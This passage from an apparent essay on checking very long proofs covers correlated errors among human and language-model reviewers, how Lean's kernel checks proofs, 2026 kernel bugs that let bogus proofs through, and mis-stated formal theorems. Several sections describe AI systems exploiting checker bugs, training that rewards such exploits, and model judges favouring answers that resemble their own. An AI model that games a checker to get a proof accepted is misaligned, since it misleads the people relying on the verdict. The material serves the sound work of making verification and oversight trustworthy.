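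*Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) proves a rigorous version of this estimate. However, Pólya's argument requires the readers to be independent and can fail badly when they are not. If a proof has 100 flaws, half with d = 0.9 and half with d = 0.1, each referee finds 50 on average, and both find about 41 of the same flaws. The formula then estimates that there are 61 flaws in total and that both referees missed two, when they actually missed about 41. The overlap is large because the referees found mostly the same easy flaws, so it is not evidence that they found nearly all the flaws in the proof.

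Planting known flaws avoids this assumption. Suppose an editor plants 20 flaws in a manuscript and sends it to three referees. If a referee finds 14, the estimate of d is 70%, although with only 20 flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. The editor can also count how many planted flaws all three referees miss. If each finds about half and their errors are independent, all three should miss the same two or three flaws. If all three miss the same seven, their errors are probably correlated, and the best estimate of M₃ is 35%, whatever the cause.

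Littlewood and colleagues wanted the faults they planted to be realistic, so they used ones found at railway-signalling contractors instead of inventing them. But because somebody had already found each of these faults, such a test is likely to underestimate the share of flaws that nobody finds.

It also takes many planted flaws to show that blind spots are rare. To be 95% confident that a panel misses fewer than 1% of flaws, an editor would have to plant about 300, and the panel would have to find every one. Even if the panel actually missed just under 1% of flaws, the Yang–Mills proof would have about a 20% chance of containing an undetected flaw, at the assumed rate of one flaw per 50 pages.

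## Evidence that reviewers miss the same errors

The Eckhardt–Lee model explains why reviewers' errors should be correlated, but not how strongly. Researchers have measured the correlation in detail for computer programs and for language models doing short tasks. There is less evidence on proof grading, and for mathematicians there are only individual cases.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

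*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and computed whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

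The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together about 126 times in the million runs, and three or more less than once. Instead, two or more failed together 1,255 times, and three or more 704 times.

One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them, although it was right more than 99.9% of the time overall. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

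Neither separate training nor experience prevented these coincidences. All the common faults in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other participants.

Some of these mistakes would be familiar to a mathematician. A program can test whether three points lie on a line by computing the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is 180° when that point is between the other two and 0° when it is at an end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program failed whenever the second did.

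When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, they gave similar answers, as the Eckhardt–Lee model would predict. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, possibly because debugging removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, the flaws left in a proof after several reviews may be the ones the next reviewer is most likely to miss.

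### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA was a leading advocate of running several versions of a program. He and three of his former students argued that the result came from casual methods and too little testing. A UCLA team had removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting the programs, and had found only one identical pair among those faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and programs with the same fault do not always fail together. Four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is unsafe when a computer rounds its numbers. That fault made more than one program fail together on only eight inputs. Knight and Leveson also pointed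 to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. That experiment, whose team had included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

Redundancy still helped. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while a majority vote among three failed on about 0.004%, roughly 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often than the average program. A safety calculation that assumed independence would therefore have greatly underestimated the vote's failure rate.

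Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. Checking that joint failures occur only once in a billion runs would take billions of runs.

### Wrong answers that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

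Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes a pair of models agree on wrong answers. On the first set, having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. On the second set, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared architecture added 8, and the same increase in accuracy added 5.

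Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. It is also an imperfect guide to reviewing, because reviewers who miss the only flaw in a proof can give just one wrong verdict, that the proof is sound, and so they necessarily agree. The relevant measure for proofs is how often two reviewers are wrong at the same time.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) designed a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

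Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

The choice of reviewer matters because any flaw in an AI-written proof has already got past the model that wrote it, and a similar model may be inclined to accept it too. However, the models that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested rejected their own faulty steps when shown them one at a time, so a model can recognize flaws in its own work.

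### How many votes a panel of models is worth

Researchers often summarize correlated judges by an effective number of votes. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Ten judges are worth ten votes if ρ is 0 and one vote if ρ is 1. However many judges join, the total cannot exceed 1/ρ.

Several studies have estimated this number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check labels for products in online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt.

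| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Adding judges beyond the first few helps little. In Kohli's panel, five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models on similar tasks and still obtained about two effective votes.

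The three frontier models in the last row were each right about 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, a second model would also be wrong about 8% of the time when the first was wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, that figure is about 60%. A majority vote among the three was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one model.

Using models from different companies does not reliably keep reviewers from missing the same errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But Hossain and colleagues found that, among frontier models, the correlation was nearly the same for pairs from different companies (0.42) as for pairs of Gemini models (0.40).

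Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation much more. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But weak judges are wrong more often, and on the same task the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three best models.

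Replacing only one or two members of a panel can make its errors more diverse without lowering its accuracy. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two models in each. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were slightly more accurate, and their errors were 25–56% more diverse by the researchers' own measure. The removed models had mostly repeated what other strong members contributed.

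Kohli also gives effective sizes for human annotators, between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, which suggests that people err more independently than models. But the comparison favours people, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 annotators chose. If most annotators misread a sentence, their mistake becomes the standard, and the models that read it properly are all marked wrong on the same item.

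Kohli also tested whether the models were struggling with the same sentences that people found hard. Human disagreement about a sentence explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved. If the same is true of proofs, people on a mixed panel might catch some of the flaws that all the models miss.

### Panels that grade proofs

Grayzel's 1,000 competition proofs allow a rough test of whether models err independently when they check mathematics. Human graders failed 659 of the proofs. The published rates imply that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strictest of the three cheap models, wrongly passed 63 of these, while the other two wrongly passed about 120 and 183. If the errors had been independent, about three of the failed proofs would have got past all three models, but about 45 did.

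Adding two more models to the strictest one helped little. Requiring all three to agree removed 18 of the strictest model's 63 wrong passes, but also rejected 12 sound proofs that it had accepted. The models' errors may be somewhat less correlated than these figures suggest, because some of the 45 wrong proofs that all three passed may have been nearly complete, falling just short of the 6 marks out of 7 needed to pass, and the human graders may have marked others too harshly.

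Running the same model again is cheaper than adding a different one, but it can help only if the model sometimes changes its verdict. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that, on competition problems, smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. Inconsistent models have more to gain from a second run, which may catch a flaw that the first run missed by chance. Repeated runs won't expose a false lemma that the model accepts every time.

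Both studies used competition problems, so they don't show how much a tenth reviewer would help with a proof several hundred pages long. A longer proof has more steps on which reviewers could differ, but a single unfamiliar definition could mislead all of them throughout.

### Errors that experts missed together

Different people can also miss the same error, and *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* describes several cases. One concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that use polynomials to turn one pair of complex numbers into another. The Jacobian of a map measures how it stretches small regions. If the Jacobian is never zero, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture says that a polynomial map with this property is also reversible as a whole.

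According to comments that the essay quotes, mathematicians considered the Jacobian conjecture a theorem from 1939, when Keller claimed a proof. Igor Shafarevich published another proof in the early 1950s and relied on the result as fact. Claude Chevalley reviewed a wrong proof and accepted it. In the 1960s, Vitushkin constructed a non-polynomial map that has a Jacobian that is never zero but cannot be reversed. His map refuted every proof known at the time, because their arguments would have applied to it too, though it did not refute the conjecture itself.

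The comments are informal and do not explain why each expert went wrong. People probably believed others had checked. Several published proofs and a favourable review by a leading mathematician look like independent confirmations, which would have given later readers less reason to examine the argument. Voevodsky gave a similar explanation for why errors in trusted authors' papers survive.

In other cases, mathematicians shared an intuition. Henri Poincaré, whom the essay also quotes, discussed Dirichlet's principle, on which many theorems of mathematical physics rest. The original short proof considered a quantity that depends on a function and is always positive, and concluded that some function must make it as small as possible. This does not follow. For example, 1/x is positive for every positive x but has no smallest value. Poincaré observed that the step looks legitimate to anyone who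 pictures the function as an electric potential, because they expect a physical system to settle into equilibrium. Readers who share that picture would all be likely to accept the step. Mathematicians later proved the principle rigorously, but at much greater length.

Newton's faulty solution to a probability problem also survived because it gave the right answer, so checking the answer could not expose the flaw. His second solution, which was correct, confirmed the answer and so helped hide the error.

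These causes call for different remedies. A reviewer who pictures the problem differently, or looks for a counterexample as Vitushkin did, may catch an error that others miss because they share an intuition. If people have relied on one another's approval, another endorsement will not help, and an editor needs evidence of how closely each of them read the proof.

### Flaws that a new reader found quickly

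Gian-Carlo Rota, a mathematician at MIT, was in hospital with his eyes bandaged when he gave a colleague a manuscript and said it had a few mistakes. After twenty minutes she told him it was all wrong. Every statement contained an error, but she corrected them all and they published the paper.

There are similar cases with AI-written proofs, such as the flaws that ProofCouncil's fresh critics and OSVerify caught after other checks had missed them.

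These cases are evidence against the idea that review quickly becomes useless. In each case, either the reader had not helped develop the argument or the method of checking changed. But a flaw that one fresh reader finds in twenty minutes may simply be easy to find, in which case most fresh readers would find it too. A first outside review would then be valuable, but the second and third would not necessarily be independent of it.

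We can't estimate how common shared blind spots are from either kind of story. Errors that lasted for decades become famous, but when a referee catches a flaw before publication, there is usually no public record. The famous cases therefore make experts look worse at finding errors than they are.

### What ten reviews are worth

The effective number of votes underestimates what a panel can do when it looks for flaws, because one valid objection can outweigh any number of approvals. The estimates in the table assume that each reviewer finds half of all flaws on average, and that detection rates vary from flaw to flaw according to a symmetric Beta distribution, chosen to produce a given correlation between reviewers. The last column uses the earlier assumptions for OpenAI's 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof, which were one flaw per 50 pages and a target of 0.125 flaws left on average.

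| Correlation | Flaws that two reviewers miss | Flaws that ten reviewers miss | Independent reviews that ten are worth | Reviews needed for the Yang–Mills proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.1% | 10 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.8% | 4.7 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 35% | 12% | 3.0 | about 680 |
| 0.56 | 39% | 21% | 2.2 | about 110,000 |

If the correlations measured on short tasks also hold for flaws in proofs, ten reviews by different language models are equivalent to two to five independent reviews, and closer to two if all ten are frontier models. At one flaw per 50 pages, ten frontier models would leave nearly five flaws in the Yang–Mills proof on average, whereas ten independent reviewers would leave about 0.02.

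The last column is much less certain. The earlier example with detection rates of 0.9 and 0.1 has a correlation of 0.64, higher than any in the table. Ten reviewers in that example are worth about 2.5 independent ones, which fits the pattern. But the Yang–Mills proof would need only 43 reviews, not 110,000, because every reviewer has at least a 10% chance of finding any flaw. The number of reviews a very long proof needs therefore depends mostly on how hard its hardest flaws are to find, which correlations between pairs of reviewers do not measure.

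## How a proof assistant checks a proof and how it can fail

Repeated review does not remove flaws that every reviewer tends to overlook. A kernel can also miss flaws, but it does so because of bugs in one small program that checks every proof the same way. According to premise 4, this is why its risk of failure does not grow with a proof's length and novelty the way it does for human readers and language models.

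### From source code to verdict

The false claim about x² = xy becomes true once it includes the hypothesis x ≠ 0. A Lean user could state and prove it like this:

```
theorem cancel (x y : ℝ) (hx : x ≠ 0) (h : x * x = x * y) : x = y := by
  apply mul_left_cancel₀ hx
  exact h
```

The first line states the theorem, with `hx` naming the hypothesis x ≠ 0 and `h` naming x·x = x·y. The other two lines are tactics. Lean processes the whole text in stages.

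1. The front end works out what the user left implicit, for example that the asterisk means multiplication of real numbers.
2. The tactic `apply` matches the goal, x = y, with the conclusion of the library rule `mul_left_cancel₀`, which goes from a·b = a·c to b = c if a ≠ 0. It sets a and b to x and c to y, and uses `hx` as the proof that a ≠ 0. That leaves one goal, x·x = x·y.
3. The tactic `exact` supplies `h`, which is a proof of that goal.
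4. Lean assembles the proof object, which applies `mul_left_cancel₀` to these values of a, b and c and to the two hypotheses.
5. The kernel checks the proof object against the stated theorem.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type, much as a programming language treats 7 as an object of type integer. Checking a proof therefore means checking types. The kernel looks up `mul_left_cancel₀` and substitutes the values, after which the rule requires proofs of x ≠ 0 and x·x = x·y. The types of `hx` and `h` match these requirements, and the result has the type x = y, which is the theorem's conclusion, so the kernel accepts the proof. It checked `mul_left_cancel₀` in the same way when the library was built, along with everything that rule depends on, down to Lean's axioms.

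If the author forgets the hypothesis x ≠ 0, there is no proof of it, `hx`, to supply. A faulty tactic might supply `h` in both places, but the kernel would reject the resulting proof object, however plausible the step looked to the author, because `h` proves x·x = x·y and the second place requires a proof of x ≠ 0.

Automated tactics sometimes produce proofs that the kernel rejects. Lean's release notes for September 2026 list a fix for this problem in two tactics, `lia` and `grind`.

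The kernel also has two harder tasks than the one in this example. It sometimes has to compute before it can compare two expressions, for example to confirm that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number. It also has to check new definitions, because a badly formed one can introduce a contradiction. Several of the bugs found in 2026 were in these parts of the kernel.

### One program for every proof

If the kernel is sound, a derivation of several million lines that it accepts is as valid as the example above, because there is no per-step error rate to compound.

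The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It has about 17 million lines, and he says in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* that a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the independent checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, using 80 processor threads.

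Length can still cause a checker to reject a sound proof. A second checker, lean4lean, stopped on five of the proof's 175,187 files because they reached its default step limit. It accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture also ran out of energy, but that problem had no such simple fix.

### Spot checks

When an informal proof is too long to read in full, checking a random sample of pages can reveal that it has many flaws but can hardly confirm that it is correct, because a single fatal flaw is enough to ruin it. Suppose the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof has one flaw, on one page. A referee who reads 50 random pages has only a 4.4% chance of seeing that page, and would have to read 1,090 pages for a 95% chance. If the proof had 23 flaws on different pages, 50 random pages would include at least one of them almost two times in three.

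Sampling can confirm a proof if someone first rewrites it in a special form. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which computer scientists proved in 1992, says that a program can turn any formal derivation into a longer, encoded text that another program can check by reading a few bits at random places, and the number of bits doesn't depend on the derivation's length. The encoded text of a valid derivation always passes. If the statement has no derivation of the permitted length, any submitted text fails at least half the time, and twenty independent checks reduce the chance of wrongly accepting such a text to less than one in a million.

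The encoding spreads every error across the whole text. In a simple code, a three-bit message gets one entry for each of the eight ways to choose some of its bits (including none), and each entry records whether the chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. The messages 110 and 111 differ in one bit, but their encoded versions differ in four of the eight entries, because half of the choices include the third bit. However long the message, changing one bit changes half the entries, so checking one entry at random has a 50% chance of finding a difference. A thousand-bit message would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, which is far too many for practical use. Proofs of the PCP theorem use shorter codes, along with tests of whether the submitted text follows the code at all.

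None of this helps with an informal proof. The encoding relies on the fixed rules of a formal system, and there is no rule for "clearly". Someone has to produce the formal derivation first, and by then a kernel can usually read the whole thing. A reader's comment on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that Lean has made the PCP theorem obsolete as a way of checking proofs. (The theorem remains important for showing that some problems are hard to solve even approximately.)

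### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A kernel's guarantee depends on the kernel having no relevant bugs, and in the summer of 2026 Lean's kernel turned out to have several. The best-known case concerned the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

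On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. Lean detected no gaps in it, and the kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account of what went wrong. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain recursive definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug meant that it failed to verify a name elsewhere. The disproof used both bugs at once. The developers describe the kernel bug as a mistake in the program and not in Lean's logic. Ordinary source code could not trigger it, because Lean's front end makes the missing check before anything reaches the kernel.

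On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement that has no valid proof in Lean and from which every other statement follows. This left no doubt that the kernel was wrong, and nobody needed to know anything about the Collatz conjecture to see it. The developers pushed a fix an hour after he reported the bug, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, which had been fixed a week earlier.

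A single proof exploited two unrelated bugs that came to light within about a week of each other. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs, which would explain the timing.

The failure was easy to notice because the bugs produced a "disproof" of a conjecture that had survived extensive testing. If someone had used the same bugs to "prove" a theorem that experts already expected to be true, the conclusion would have given them no reason to look for a fault.

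A kernel bug is easier to recover from than an error in the literature. Once the developers fix the kernel, anyone can rerun it on every stored proof and see which ones fail. When Rempe-Gillen found the error in Baker's theorem, he had to sort the affected papers by reading them.

### Other failures of trusted code

A week before the Collatz case, Patrick Hulin found another bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. People using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, notes that users have found such bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle.

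In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to make Lean accept a proof of False, all found by the company's internal models. Lean's release notes for August 2026 describe the faults:

- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made some later answers depend on the order of the questions.
- A test for whether an expression is a proposition gave an answer in some cases where it should have rejected the expression.
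- A counter used in managing memory could overflow, which corrupted the data the kernel was working on.

The last of these was not a mistake in applying logical rules. A kernel also depends on the software beneath it. The same release required a newer version of an arithmetic library because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

Users can also extend what they trust without noticing. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a very short bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. Lean lets users run compiled code to settle a calculation quickly and accept the answer as an axiom. The compiled version of one text-handling function disagreed with its logical definition, which produced a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. Users can detect this kind of problem by having Lean list the axioms a theorem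 depends on. For this proof, the list included an extra axiom, which showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### Accidents and searches

How much these bugs threaten premise 4 depends heavily on whether the proof comes from someone who makes honest mistakes or from a system searching for anything the kernel will accept.

Suppose that during a long project the authors submit a million faulty proofs to the kernel, and that one faulty proof in a trillion has the form that a bug lets through. (Both figures are invented.) The chance that at least one of them gets through is then about one in a million. A project ten times as long would have ten times the risk, so length still matters in principle, but the risk starts very low.

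The available evidence suggests that such accidents are very rare. According to Lean's developers, the three August bugs all needed deliberately constructed input and did not threaten a project that only checks its own ordinary source code. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that checking proofs with several programs worked well for many years, and that people found very few bugs that could make a false theorem pass. But hardly anyone was trying to deceive the kernel in those years, so that record is weak evidence of how the kernel will cope with a system that tries thousands of unusual inputs.

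When an AI system searches for proofs, the risk of accepting a bogus one depends mainly on how hard the system searches and how often it can find a real proof instead. Suppose a system, always using the same kernel, finds a way to exploit it on one in every 1,000 problems that it can't solve honestly. If it can solve 900 of 1,000 routine problems, only about one accepted proof in 9,000 is bogus. If it can solve only ten of 1,000 famous open problems, about one in 11 is bogus. If all the statements are false, every accepted proof is bogus.

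The length of the proof hardly matters, because an exploit may take only a few lines and a system that has found one can use it to prove anything. Training could encourage such exploits. If developers reward a model whenever the kernel accepts its proof, and the model happens to find a bug, they will reward it for using the bug again, just as training against a language-model grader favours flaws that the grader misses.

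An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from one of the August bugs, so AI systems can exploit such bugs. But Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, and he calls the apparent examples publicity stunts. That is reassuring about the models he has seen, but he can report only the attempts that were discovered.

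Premise 4 therefore holds only in a narrower form. The chance that a kernel fails on honest work is tiny and grows slowly with the length of the proof, but the kernel alone is not enough when proofs come from a system under strong pressure to get them accepted.

### Defence by several checkers

The usual defence is to check an untrusted proof with several programs instead of one. The proof is first exported, which means writing out all its definitions and proof objects as plain data. This guards against malicious programs in the Lean file, which could interfere with a kernel running in the same process. Exploiting Hulin's bug required such a program, so, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, the bug did not affect people who followed the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

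Independent checkers then read the exported data. If different people wrote them in different languages, a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The Eckhardt–Lee model is a reason for caution, though, because the parts of a kernel that are hard for one programmer are probably hard for others. Of the summer's four bugs in the official kernel that a bogus proof could exploit even after export (the Collatz bug and the three from August), nanoda shared one. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug, because its author had adapted that part from the official kernel. Lean's page on the checker warns that it is "not really an independent implementation" for this reason.

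Even so, the two checkers did not share the same bug. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected the bogus proof that nanoda accepted, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof. If they are right, running current versions of both would have exposed all four. An old version is a much weaker defence because anyone can read about the bugs that have since been fixed.

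Adding checkers makes an attack harder, but the chance of a successful attack is not the product of their failure rates. If a random faulty proof has a one in a million chance of getting past each of two checkers, and the checkers fail independently, it has a one in a trillion chance of getting past both. An attacker who knows a bug in each, however, can combine the bugs, as the Collatz disproof did, and succeed every time. The attacker must find a usable bug in every checker, which becomes harder as the checkers grow in number and variety. Breitner reports that a public collection, the Lean Kernel Arena, now has 36 checkers.

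However, all of these programs implement the same logic. If Lean's logic were inconsistent, a proof of a false statement could pass every one of them even if none had a bug. Breitner wanted a checker that would deal with both problems. On 30 July, he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a simpler system based on set theory. After a few weeks, the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

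He then created con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof covers the whole program in advance, so the checker does not have to justify each step as it runs. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), con-leche and another checker, con-ron, both have formal proofs of this kind relative to set theory. If the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, neither Lean's logic nor a mistake in the checker's design can make them accept a false theorem. Some program still has to check the correctness proof, and the computer still has to run the checker correctly. But the correctness proof is the same for every theorem, so people can examine it once at length.

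Con-leche accepted Alpöge's entire proof in just over three minutes. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron had given no verdict because the proof used a kind of definition they did not support. The day after the release, after several other checkers had also accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in it. Dozens of people had compiled the code on their own machines, so a hardware fault is very unlikely to explain the result. None of the checkers can test whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so people must check that separately.

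### What formalization costs

For most of the history of proof assistants, the main objection to mechanical checking was the labour it required. In 2008, Thomas Hales gave the standard estimate as one week per textbook page, or $150 a page at an outsourced wage. His own project, Flyspeck, averaged roughly three weeks per page of the proof's text. The estimate had hardly changed by 2025. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks, even when the computer already has all the necessary definitions. At one week a page, the Yang–Mills proof would take one person 22 years to formalize.

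OpenAI's models formalized the Yang–Mills result at a pace of about 31 pages a day. The ten results that the company published in August 2026 also show how much the work has changed. An internal version of its model Astra found them, and they cover a wide range of mathematics:

- In geometry, the model found new limits on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space, and settled Ehrhart's conjecture about the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes.
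- In algebra, it disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture and showed that non-sofic groups exist, which means that not every group can be approximated by shuffles of finite sets.
- In computer science, it proved results about error-correcting codes, the size of arithmetic circuits, quantum games with two players, and a problem about grids of points that matters for cryptography.
- In combinatorics, it improved a bound on colouring networks without creating a triangle of one colour, and resolved two conjectures about how many links a network can have if it avoids certain patterns.

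People used the same model to turn these arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for its Sol model. At Hales's outsourced wage, that would have paid for formalizing 13 textbook pages. But the estimate doesn't include formalization, and OpenAI gave no figure for that, so nobody outside the company can calculate a cost per page.

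Other evidence also points to a large fall in human effort. By September, Anthropic had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, and Computational Complexity remarked that this had "hardly caused a stir". In July 2025, a Rocq proof about a payment system took four person-weeks, according to Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*. The company says it would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95% of that work, which would cut the time to less than a week, but this is a guess because nobody has repeated the project.

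Formalization still takes effort, and more than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof. Checking a formal proof can also take a lot of memory. Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes for running the full set of checks on Alpöge's proof. But the size of a formal proof may depend more on how a model wrote it than on the mathematics. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted the shorter version in a five-hour run.

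Explaining such a proof to people still takes much more work than checking it. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a readable account of Alpöge's argument with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and deduces the Riemann Hypothesis from one central inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

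## Whether the formal statement says what the theorem says

Every independent checker could accept a Lean proof of the wrong theorem, so a person or a language model still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. If this judgement becomes less reliable as theorems become more novel, premise 4 is doubtful even if kernels never fail.

### An open problem with an easy proof

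A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists. A Lean user might try to state that there are none:

```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n

theorem no_odd_perfect (n : ℕ) (h1 : 1 < n) (h2 : Odd n) : ¬ IsPerfect n
```

This definition is subtly wrong because `divisors` includes the number itself. The divisors of any n above 1 add up to at least n + 1, so no number above 1 is perfect by this definition, odd or even. The formal theorem therefore has a short proof that any kernel would correctly accept, but the original problem is still open. Replacing `divisors` with `properDivisors` fixes the definition.

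An impossible hypothesis has the same effect, because a claim about all objects of some kind is automatically true if there are none. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of the seven prize problems, has contained several such faults. The Hodge conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers. In the formal version, conflicting requirements meant that no shape had any complex points, so the conjecture was automatically true. An encoding mistake in P versus NP put every yes-or-no problem into NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would then have been easy to prove, because there are yes-or-no problems that no computer can solve.

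The Navier–Stokes problem has four alternatives, A to D, and a proof of any one of them solves it. The seemingly natural formal statement, "A or B or C or D", can be proved without studying fluids. Alternative A is that, with no outside force, every suitable smooth starting state leads to motion that stays smooth for ever. Alternative C is that this fails for some starting state and some force. If A is false, the starting state that refutes it also makes C true, with a force of zero, so one of the two must hold. The maintainers removed the combined statement in June 2026, but it returned in July and they removed it again in September.

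### What people still have to read

Even with these risks, mechanical checking greatly reduces what people have to read. They need to read only the final statement and the definitions it relies on, directly or through other definitions, not the proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the most favourable case. It says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. A formal version fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition, powers and inequalities, which Lean's users have relied on for years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* puts Wiles's 1995 proof at 129 pages. According to a technical note from Anthropic, people wrote no Lean for the company's formalization beyond the one-line statement. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude agents wrote the rest, including 30,300 intermediate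 theorems.

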